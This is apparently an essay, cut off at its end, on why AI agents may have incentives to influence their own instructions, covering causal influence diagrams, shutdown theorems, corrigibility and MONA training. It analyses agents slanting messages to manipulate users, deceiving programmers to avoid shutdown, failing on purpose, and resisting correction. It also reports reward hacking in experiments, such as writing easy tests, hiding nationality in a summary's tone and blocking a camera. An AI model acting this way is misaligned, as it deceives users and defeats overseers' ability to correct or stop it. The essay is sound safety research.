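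The incentive can also be present whether the influence is acceptable or manipulative. Suppose the assistant can also send an honest warning about its record at B, after which 70% of users order A, and suppose slanting carries an expected fine of 1. The assistant's expected utility is 6.6 with the neutral message, 7.2 with the slanted message and 7.8 with the honest warning, so it sends the warning. If users ordered as though they had read the neutral message, its expected utility would fall to 6.6, so the order has a control incentive. A designer who removed that incentive would also remove the assistant's reason to warn users.

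Some systems are useful only because they have a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of their content recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. It has a control incentive on those predicted clicks, which is why it still shows people posts they want to see.

The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help with "subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". Carey makes the same point and adds that measuring this strength requires detailed knowledge of how strongly each variable affects the next.

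This leaves out a comparison designers care about, between doing the work better and getting easier work. Suppose the assistant can either slant its message or spend the same time practising B, but not both. If practice raises its success at B from 50% to 80%, practising and sending a neutral message earns 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.4. Slanting earns 8.2, so the assistant practises. If practice raises its success only to 70%, practising earns 7.8 and the assistant slants instead, even though the diagram is the same in both cases.

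A designer who had all these numbers could calculate the gain directly and would hardly need the diagram. Carey suggests that the graphical criteria are most useful when experts know what affects what but not by how much. The designer may also be unable to estimate the incentive's strength from the agent's own model of the world, because control incentives depend on combinations of events that can never occur together, and Carey sees less reason to expect an agent to have learned about those.

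An incentive can also exist without being visible in behaviour. Suppose the cost of 2 for slanting comes from a 10% chance of being caught and fined 20. A tester would then see only neutral messages. If the chance of being caught fell to 7%, the expected fine would drop to 1.4 and the assistant would start slanting its messages, even though its objective and abilities had not changed. Whether trained systems behave this way is an empirical question.

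An agent can also change an instruction only as a side effect. Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which includes such effects. It is present if every optimal policy can move the variable more than a chosen threshold away from its value under a baseline policy, such as always sending neutral messages. A diagram admits an impact incentive if the decision has directed paths to both the variable and a utility node, even if the variable itself doesn't affect the utility.

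An assistant whose utility depends only on how many words it writes, regardless of what the user orders, has no control incentive on the order. But if long messages happen to make A look attractive, every optimal policy still leads users to order A more often. Removing the path from the order to the utility removes the agent's reason to influence the order, but the agent's behavior may still change the order as a side effect.

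Carey and colleagues also warn about *proxies*, variables that tend to move together. Suppose the assistant's fee depended on the user's mood instead of the order, and cheerful users tended to order A. The assistant would have a control incentive on the mood but not on the order, yet it would send much the same messages as an assistant trying to get orders for A. So the absence of an incentive on one variable is reassuring only if there is also no incentive on any of its proxies.

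Whether an incentive is present can depend on how the modeller describes the agent. Carey gives the example of *Q-learning*, in which a system learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, its action affects the future state of the world, which affects the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the future state. But the modeller could instead treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so no path from the action to the estimate runs through the future state, and the agent's effect on that state counts as a side effect.

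The two-task assistant could work in the same way. It might have learned a score of 6.6 for the neutral message and 8.2 for the slanted one, and pick the message with the higher score. In a diagram where the score is the utility, the user's order is not on any path to the score, so there is no control incentive on the order. The assistant still sends the slanted message, which scores higher only because of the orders that earlier slanted messages produced. Carey points out that such a system is physically identical under either description, and that any harm it does may be just as finely tuned to its objective. A designer who wants reassurance from a missing path therefore needs a diagram that includes the process that produced the scores.

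When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens only if the agent sets two dials to 9, one after the other. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has a control incentive on the second, because the second dial then determines whether the lock opens. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does with the second, so it has no such incentive. Likewise, an assistant that will refuse every task gains nothing by influencing which one the user orders. Without a path, there is still no control incentive at any decision, whatever the agent does at the others. But when there is a path, whether the assistant gains from influencing the order depends on how it will respond to it.

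## Which assumptions turn the criterion into an impossibility argument?

A directed path from the decision through the instruction to the utility shows that an agent could gain by influencing its instructions. To conclude that the agent will do so, we need five premises:

1. The agent maximises expected utility over outcomes.
2. Some option open to it changes the chance of an instruction.
3. The instructions whose chances it can change differ in attainable value.
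4. The agent's objective gives it credit for effects that run through the instruction.
5. Some way of influencing the instruction gains the agent more than it costs.

The conclusion is that the agent does best by influencing the instruction.

The conclusion follows from comparing the slanted message with the best option that leaves the chance of each order at its default. In the two-task example, that option is the neutral message, which has an expected utility of 6.6. Slanting raises the chance of an order for A from 0.4 to 0.8 (premise 2), an order for A is worth 4 more than an order for B (premise 3), and the assistant's objective includes the resulting gain of 1.6 (premise 4). If slanting itself reduces utility by less than 1.6 (premise 5), the slanted message has higher expected utility than every option that keeps the default chances, so an expected utility maximiser (premise 1) will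 not choose any of those options. It may choose another message with even higher expected utility, but that message must also change the chances of the orders.

Costs here include missed opportunities, such as the chance to spend the same time practising B.

If premise 2, 3 or 4 fails, the agent gains nothing through the instruction, so premise 5 normally fails as well. They are still worth listing separately because a designer would have to make each one fail in a different way. For each premise, the table gives a small change to the two-task example that makes it fail.

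| Change to the example | Premise it breaks | Neutral message | Slanted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant copies whatever a human clerk would write | 1 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Users place their orders before they read the message | 2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| The assistant succeeds at either task 90% of the time | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| The designer scores messages as if 40% of users always ordered A | 4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
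| Slanting carries an expected fine of 2 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The copying assistant would still earn more by slanting its messages, but it doesn't choose them by what they earn. When the designer fixes the share of orders for scoring, slanting still brings in more orders for A, but the extra orders don't affect the assistant's score.

A causal influence diagram covers only part of this argument. The arrow from message to order makes premise 2 possible, and the arrow from order to payment makes premise 3 possible. Premises 1 and 4 come from assuming that the agent maximises the whole payment. The diagram doesn't show whether influence is worth its cost.

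### Following an instruction without preferring one

So far the argument applies to one agent at a time. An impossibility argument would have to show that every agent that follows instructions satisfies all five premises, and it fails at premise 3.

U(i, a) is the utility the agent gets when the human gives instruction i and the agent then takes action a. The attainable value V(i) is the largest U(i, a) over all actions open to the agent. An agent has a reason to follow instructions if the *action* that achieves this maximum changes with i. Premise 3 requires the *maximum itself* to change with i, and neither condition implies the other.

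Suppose the timer assistant earns 10 for the setting the user ordered and 0 for any other. Its best action then changes with the order, but V is 10 for both orders. Conversely, an assistant that can only do A, and earns 9 if the user ordered A but 2 if the user ordered B, strongly prefers that the user order A, yet it does the same thing after either order.

The agent's utility must therefore depend on the instruction if the agent is to follow it, but the highest utility it can reach doesn't have to. This refutes the unqualified claim that no agent can follow instructions without a reason to influence them. Soares and colleagues also give a counterexample for shutdown. In their model, making the reward for shutting down equal to the most the agent could get by continuing removes its reason to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed.

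It may still be true, more modestly, that agents that are useful in realistic settings nearly always satisfy the premises, and that any change that breaks a premise also makes them less useful.

### What the theorems prove

Soares and colleagues proved that a badly chosen reward for shutting down can give an agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button, even when interfering reduces the value of carrying on. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to an agent, and its programmers press the button half the time by default. Deceiving them cuts the chance of a press to 10% but reduces the value of carrying on to 9. If c is the reward for shutting down, the expected value is 5 + 0.5c without deception and 8.1 + 0.1c with it, so the agent does better by deceiving them whenever c is below 7.75.

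If a deception that lost the agent the same amount of utility could raise the chance of a button press to 90%, it would be worthwhile whenever c is above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent uses neither deception, because neither gains more utility than it loses. If deception loses the agent only 0.1 instead of 1, this range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. A designer who relies on this loss to deter manipulation therefore has less room for error as the agent gets better at manipulating.

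These results assume an expected utility maximiser. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that apply more widely. In the setting for the First Theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It believes that these options change the chance of a press and have no other effect on what happens later. The theorem has six conditions:

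- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between two prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it.
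- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to evaluate its options now.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it does not care whether it tried to interfere with the button, as long as everything else is the same.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. The proof shows that how much the agent likes each outcome doesn't depend on which option led to it, because the option changes nothing else the agent cares about. The options therefore differ only in how likely they make each outcome, so by Better Chances the agent picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

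The proof treats the two outcomes alike, so it also applies when the outcomes are an order for A and an order for B. The slanted message lowers the chance of an order for B from 60% to 20%. An assistant that meets the conditions and prefers what follows an order for A will therefore slant its messages, whether or not anyone can put numbers on its preferences.

This result goes beyond the graph criterion because it predicts what the agent will do, including whether it will make a press more or less likely. It also assumes less than premise 1, since the agent can have preferences that no utility function represents. But Thornley gets this stronger conclusion by building premises 2 and 5 into the setting, where interference always changes the chance of a press and the agent never gives anything up to interfere. Premise 3 becomes the assumption that the agent prefers one outcome to the other.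 The other two theorems give reasons to expect that agents will have such a preference and will act on it even when they must give something up.

The Second Theorem adds *Completeness*, which requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must prefer to Y anything that it prefers to X. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs.

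This supports premise 3 without the random parameters that the measure-zero argument needed. A useful agent has to discriminate between better and worse results, so it can be indifferent between only a few pairs of short and long runs. However, its incentive in a given situation depends on just one pair, what it expects if it shuts down and what it expects if it continues, and a designer might be able to make the agent indifferent between the two. Thornley therefore concludes only that useful agents will "often" try to prevent or cause a press.

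The Third Theorem is about what an agent would give up to delay shutdown. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. Suppose a fact-finding agent would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now and nothing at the next, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down straight away or after one idle step. It then prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts later to discovering 50 facts now and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts now to stay on for one more step.

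An agent that will accept a loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. This makes premise 5 more plausible for useful agents, since most useful work takes some patience. But the theorem only concerns how much an agent is willing to give up. Thornley leaves open whether humans can ensure that interfering with the button would require a greater sacrifice than that.

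Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, so indifference to having interfered looks like the easiest condition to give up. But Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block access to the button might still use misleading arguments or build a decoy button, and a dislike that was strong enough in training might be too weak when the agent has much more to gain by interfering.

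Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent that cares about human preferences would dislike such interference without any special training. He also argues that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

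The dog example shows that an agent can obey an instruction it would rather not have received. This is relevant to obedience, but an agent can also influence an instruction before anyone gives it. A dog that drops things on command may still learn to eat them where nobody can see. Thorstad's point about caring for human preferences is more relevant to influence, because an agent that cares about what people prefer has a reason not to manipulate them even before they make a request. But this assumes that designers can build an agent that cares enough.

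### Whose model has to satisfy the premises?

The premises can be true in one model of a situation and false in another. The designer has a model, the agent may have its own, and either can be wrong about how the world works. The probabilities in Thornley's theorems are the agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly thinks it can prevent a press of the shutdown button will still try. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) instead defines an optimal agent by the reward it actually gets, whatever it believes. Control incentives also depend on how the world works.

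Suppose slanting lowers the assistant's utility by 0.5, and the assistant wrongly believes that it raises the chance of an order for A only from 40% to 50%. The assistant expects to gain 0.4 and lose 0.5, so it sends the neutral message, although slanting would actually give it 1.1 more expected utility. An assistant that overestimates its persuasiveness may keep sending slanted messages even if no user ever changes an order because of them. An accurate model then contains no control incentive on the order, but the assistant is still trying to steer its users.

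Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind whose own model leaves the instruction out. MuZero doesn't represent the fact that humans can turn it off, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down.

To predict what a planning agent will do, we should read premises 2, 3 and 5 as claims about its beliefs. A system that learns by trial and error may have no explicit beliefs about its users, but training reinforces whichever messages actually earned more reward, so for such a system we should read the premises as claims about its training environment. The difference between beliefs and facts matters less for more capable agents, because their beliefs are more likely to be accurate.

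Any guarantee that the incentive is absent depends on the designer's model, which may be missing an arrow. Gunter and colleagues study how wrong a model can be while a related guarantee still holds. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent cannot leave. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin does so in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead".

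Playing dead means going to a state that closely resembles a safe state but that the agent can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, by the paper's measure of similarity, and still lead to policies under which the agent never shuts down. A designer's model of the environment can therefore be almost exactly right and still support a false guarantee that the agent will shut down.

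### Default, hard or impossible

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims: that agents by default have a reason to influence their instructions, that this reason is hard to remove, and that nobody can remove it. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Soares and colleagues make the default claim about agents with mistaken goals, citing earlier work that suggests "almost all" rational agents have a reason to protect their current preferences, and so to resist correction. Critics object to the way of counting agents that "almost all" requires. Thorstad discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour on the training data. For each such function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, swapping two rewards can produce others that favour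 staying on, at least for a patient agent. With enough alternatives to shutdown, most of these functions favour staying on.

Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible, because trained systems carry lessons over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects similarly to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that particular agent will behave.

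The measure-zero argument for control incentives has the same weakness. But the default claim about instructions can rest on more ordinary grounds. In the two-task example, a designer who offers equal rewards for unequally difficult tasks creates the incentive unintentionally, and it remains until the designer acts to remove it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case that the incentive is hard to remove. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare changing an agent's goals to offering someone a pill that would make them want to murder people. The person would refuse, even though they would be happy to murder after taking it, because they judge the change by their current values.

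*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces this passage and two related ones, argues more broadly that corrigibility is "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and to the agent a programmer's correction is another obstacle. The post predicts that trying to make an AI system both very capable and very corrigible will damage at least one of those properties.

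They also explain why a simple repair fails. A designer can scale the rewards so that an agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses its button, but this works only until the agent's prospects change. Suppose the designer makes orders for A and B both worth 9 by raising the reward for B. If the assistant then loses a tool and its success rate at A falls to 60%, an order for A is worth only 6, and the assistant gains by steering users towards B.

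A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objects that such problems "basically don't matter for the behavior of our LLM agents", and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, as the example. If this is right, those agents do not satisfy premise 1 closely enough for the argument to predict their behaviour. A more consistently goal-directed agent might still be hard to correct.

Much of the evidence that the problem is hard consists of failed attempts, and a short search by a small field is weak evidence that no solution exists. Thornley goes through the theorems' conditions and finds none that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that also keeps it open to shutdown. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no algorithm yet made systems accept correction across plausible toy examples. Yudkowsky and Soares report that workshops with several mathematicians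 produced no really good idea, but they add that researchers have not necessarily "exhausted" the territory and that the problem has had far less effort than string theory.

Other researchers accept the default claim but are more hopeful about removing the incentive. Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" summarises why an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. But in the same book, *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that machines uncertain about their objectives "will allow themselves to be switched off", a passage quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Paul Christiano has proposed agents that choose the actions their overseer would approve of, and Carey and Everitt list these among the designs for which corrigibility is relevant to safety.

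Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, largely agreed with their pessimism in an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025. But he thought an AI system might be corrigible if corrigibility were its only goal, because other goals would give it reasons to resist correction. At that time, essentially nobody had tested the idea in experiments.

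Each theorem applies only to agents that meet its conditions, so the theorems don't show that removing the incentive is impossible. Thornley uses them to guide the search for a solution. If an agent leaves its button alone in a situation where the theorems imply it would interfere, it must violate at least one of the conditions. A designer should therefore be no more confident that an agent will leave the button alone in such a situation than that it violates a condition.

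## What if the agent acts only after the instruction is given?

The simplest way to stop an agent from changing the probability of an instruction is to have the human give the instruction before the agent acts. The agent's actions then can't affect which instruction was given. The agent still needs a reason to follow the instruction, and the causal framework has a separate concept for this.

### Responding without influencing

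Suppose the user orders A or B without reading any message, and the assistant's only decision is which task to attempt. It gets a reward of 10 for completing the ordered task and 0 for completing the other. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the order to the decision because the assistant sees the order. Arrows also run from both the order and the decision to the reward.

A policy *responds* to a variable if setting that variable by an intervention would change the decision for at least one combination of the random terms. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. The intervention happens after the agent has chosen its policy, so the agent cannot change it to account for the intervention. Here the only optimal policy is to attempt whatever the user ordered. If a third party replaced an order for A with an order for B, the assistant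 would attempt B, so the order has a response incentive.

The diagram alone is enough to test whether such an incentive is possible:

1. As in the test for value of control, delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that cannot help the agent choose. An observation cannot help if, once the agent knows its decision and its other observations, this one carries no further information about any utility the decision can affect.
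2. Look for a directed path from the variable to the decision in the diagram that remains.

A diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if there is such a path. Without one, some optimal policy ignores all the unhelpful observations, and under that policy changing the variable does not affect the decision.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, but gender has no effect on grades, so step 1 deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. Race is not an input to the model, but a path runs from race through the school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. Such an incentive is unwelcome in admissions, but a designer does want an agent to respond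 to a shutdown button. Similarly, if an advertisement affects what users order, an obedient assistant has a response incentive on the advertisement even if it never observes the advertisement.

In the two-task diagram, step 1 keeps the arrow from the order to the decision because the order affects the payment. With a flat fee, step 1 would delete that arrow. Step 1 could also keep the arrow if the order didn't affect the payment but was evidence of something that did, such as what the user wants.

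No directed path runs from the decision to the order, because the order has an arrow into the decision and a path back would create a cycle. The assistant therefore has no control incentive on the order, whatever the numbers are. The order still has value of control, because the assistant would earn more if every user ordered A, but the assistant cannot make that happen. Responding to an instruction therefore doesn't in itself give an agent a reason to influence it.

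A response incentive also does not guarantee obedience, because it requires only that the decision change with the instruction, not that it change in the way the human asked. An assistant paid to do the opposite of every order would have a response incentive too. In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphs cannot be used to distinguish appropriate responses from other ones.

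### How the agent's influence returns

This protection works only if the instruction comes before everything the agent does, and few useful assistants work that way. A vague request, for instance, often calls for a clarifying question. Suppose the user hasn't said which task they mean, and the assistant earns its payment only for the task they have in mind. If it doesn't ask, its best guess is A, which is right 40% of the time and earns 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. If it asks neutrally, it earns 6.6 as before. If it asks a leading question that brings 80% of users to answer A, and is then paid for the task they name, it earns 8.2. Banning all questions would remove the 1.6 gained by leading users, but also the 3.0 gained by finding out what they mean.

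An assistant that never asks or advises can still affect later orders through its work. Suppose a user's first order is for B, and the user judges the assistant by the result. If the assistant succeeds, 40% of the user's later orders are for A, and if it fails, 80% are. Failing on purpose lowers the assistant's expected utility from the first order by 5. It also raises the chance of failure from 50% to 100%, which makes each later order worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 more on average. With seven or more orders still to come, the assistant does better by failing on purpose. In a conversation of many turns, every reply except the last comes before another instruction, so each can affect later instructions in this way.

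The path can also return when we treat a whole policy as one decision, in which the agent chooses in advance how it will act in every situation. Everitt and colleagues note that their single-decision theorems cover this case. The agent chooses its policy before any instruction is given, even if it takes every action after one. Suppose users hear from each other how the assistant behaves, and a reputation for refusing B raises the share of orders for A from 40% to 80%. Attempting both tasks earns 6.6, while always refusing B earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2.

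An assistant that decided case by case would never refuse, because once a user has ordered B, attempting it earns 5 and refusing earns nothing. Refusal is better only when we compare whole policies, as a training process does if it keeps whichever policy earns most overall. Such a process can favour refusal even though no single refusal earns the assistant more.

### Models with several decisions

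Treating the policy as one decision makes the theorems applicable, but it hides which of the agent's choices carries the incentive. Carey keeps the decisions separate. To test one of them, he fixes what the agent does at all the others, which leaves an ordinary model with a single decision. As with the combination lock, the answer can depend on what he fixes, so he distinguishes four versions of each incentive, from strongest to weakest:

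- it is present whatever the agent does at its other decisions;
- it is present under every optimal policy;
- it is present under at least one optimal policy;
- it is present for at least one way of acting at the other decisions, optimal or not.

Each version implies the ones below it. We can rule out all four by redrawing every other decision as an ordinary variable and finding no path for the remaining decision.

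Suppose the assistant chooses a message before the order is given and chooses which task to attempt afterwards. Every optimal policy attempts the ordered task, so the message carries a control incentive on the order under every optimal policy. That incentive disappears if the assistant is going to refuse every task. The choice of task carries no control incentive on the order under any policy, because it is made after the order is given. A designer could therefore focus on the message rather than the choice of task.

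The two decisions also interact, because influencing the order makes obeying it less useful. After a neutral message, obeying yields 6.6 and attempting A regardless yields 3.6, so reading the order adds 3.0. After a slanted message, the figures are 8.2 and 7.2, so reading the order adds only 1.0. If the slanted message persuaded everyone, always attempting A would be optimal and the response incentive would disappear. The assistant would appear perfectly obedient, but its objective would give it no reason to do B if someone unexpectedly ordered B.

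Fixing the other decisions is not always realistic, because in many systems they adapt. In their post, Everitt and colleagues give the example of an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding their actions. The actor chooses actions, and the critic scores each one and learns to make its scores match the reward that follows. If we treat the actor as the agent and the score as its utility, the single-decision test shows no control incentive on the future state of the world, for the same reason as in Carey's Q-learning example. Yet the actor behaves as if trying to control that state to get more reward.

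The missing influence operates through the critic's learning. Suppose the two-task assistant is an actor whose critic has learned to score the neutral message 6.6 and the slanted one 8.2. If the designer then doubles the reward for B to 20, the neutral message yields an average reward of 9.6 and the slanted one 9.2. A critic that keeps learning will eventually score the neutral message higher, and the actor will switch to it. If the critic is frozen, the actor will keep sending slanted messages. The single-decision test is therefore correct for the actor with the frozen critic but misleading for the one whose critic keeps learning. Everitt and colleagues suggest using the test only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change being considered.

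### Effects that carry over between episodes

Designers often divide training into *episodes*, such as single conversations, and reward the system only for what happens within each one. An assistant trained this way should have no reason to influence the instructions in later episodes, because they don't affect its reward in the current one. In practice, the learning algorithm may still reward it for doing so.

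Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a very small game. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but 1 less in the next. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperating corresponds to an assistant accepting less reward now in exchange for easier instructions later.

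An ordinary learning algorithm almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Learners in large populations often cooperated, even though the rewards were the same and each learner still ignored future rewards. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round tended to score higher, so the selection step copied them, and more frequent selection made this unintended cooperation more common.

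Cooperation also appeared without any selection between learners. In three of five runs of Q-learning, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included a benefit that the previous choice had caused.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner gets the later benefit. This reduced cooperation almost to its original level in most settings, but cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also made it change users' interests faster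 and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed users' interests more for the same accuracy.

These toy experiments cannot show how much real users would change. The learner in the game had a single adjustable number, and the simulation assumed that recommending a topic always increases interest in it. But the experiments do show that the reward function alone doesn't determine how far ahead a system acts. A company that kept whichever version of an assistant had earned most over the past month would add a similar selection step. This could favour versions that shape later orders, even if each had trained only on single conversations.

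### Short-horizon training with approval

Later work gave language models a short horizon within a task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards expected to follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action is likely to be, made without observing its consequences.

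For the two-task assistant, training would reward the message only for the overseer's approval of it. The reward for completing the task would count only towards the later choice of how to do the task, when the instruction is already fixed. Farquhar and colleagues apply the path criterion to the general case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from each action through every later state to later rewards. Under MONA, those rewards are not utilities for the current action, so the agent choosing it has no control incentive on later states or rewards. The agent can still have a control incentive on the approval, for example to make a poor action look good to the overseer.

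They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards and changing only whether later rewards affect earlier steps.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns a reward for passing those tests. The reward for the tests covers their correctness but not how thoroughly they check the code. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned more reward than under MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
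- **Loan decisions.** The same model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matches it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summary and beat the best score possible without it. Under MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.
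- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box go in. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. Under MONA, it pushes in one box and stops.

The coding task is closest to the two-task example, because the model helps to set the standard it must then meet. The results came from ten runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned. MONA does not prevent shortcuts that need only one step, such as code that stores the answers to the tests.

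Approval must not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, approval depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the summaries' tone again, this time for the frozen copy to read.

The paper proves that if approval equals the best expected future reward after each action, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original long-term reward. For the two-task assistant, that approval would be 6.6 for the neutral message and 8.2 for the slanted one, so the assistant would send the slanted message even though it would have no control incentive on the order. MONA helps only if the overseer doesn't approve of slanting or doesn't foresee how well it works.

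An agent without this incentive can still behave badly. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore stumble on a plan that works well in the long run, and that plan may be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberately searching for such plans.

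Building a good source of approval is hard even in a simple setting. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repeated the camera task with approval from a learned model instead of perfect approval. In small pilot runs, the best version never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did what the designer intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath attributes the gap to the agent learning too little, not to a new way of cheating.

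### The price of ignoring later instructions

An agent that gives no weight to later instructions has no reason to prepare for them. Suppose that after finishing a task, the assistant can write notes that raise its chance of success at B from 50% to 80% on the next order. Writing them takes effort that lowers its utility by 0.5, but adds 3 to the expected value of the next order if that order is for B. If 60% of orders are for B, the notes add 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the expected value of the next order. An assistant that counts only the current step does not write them, because it counts the loss of 0.5 and ignores the later gain.

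Approval can supply the missing reason, since the notes are worth writing if the overseer values them at more than 0.5. But this works only for preparation whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as an option for much more capable ones.

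Preparation also matters for keeping an agent under control. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault. An agent that ignores later instructions has no reason to break the button or to fix it, because the button affects only what the agent will hear later. Its overseer would have to reward repairs and reports directly, and could do so only for faults the overseer could recognise.

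## What if the instruction is only evidence of what the human wants?

In the designs so far, the instruction itself determines what the agent is rewarded for. A designer can instead reward the agent for giving the human what they want and let it treat the instruction as evidence of what that is. A misleading instruction is then useless to the agent, so it may have no reason to distort the instruction.

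Suppose 40% of users want task A and 60% want B, and the assistant earns 10 if it completes the task the user wants, whatever they order. The diagram gains a node for the user's wants and another for the task the assistant attempts:

- message (D) → order (I) → task attempted → payment (U)
- user's wants → order (I)
- user's wants → payment (U)

The assistant also remembers its message when it picks a task, which adds an arrow from the message to the task attempted. The order affects the payment only through what the assistant does next, so no arrow connects the two directly. But a directed path still runs from the message through the order to the payment, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the order.

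The assistant now benefits from orders that accurately reflect what users want. Suppose users order what they want after a neutral message, but the slanted message leads two-thirds of those who want B to order A. Orders for A rise from 40% to 80%, as before. With the neutral message, the assistant's average utility is still 6.6. With the slanted message, only half the orders for A come from users who want A. Attempting A is still the best response to such an order, but it now yields an average of 4.5 instead of 9. The assistant's average utility is therefore 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.6, so slanting the message lowers it by 2.0, whereas before it raised it by 1.6.

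The assistant now gains by making orders more informative. If a tenth of the users in each group misread the neutral message and ordered the wrong task, the assistant would earn 0.9 × 6.6 = 5.94. A clearer message that prevented those mistakes would add 0.66.

### The off-switch game

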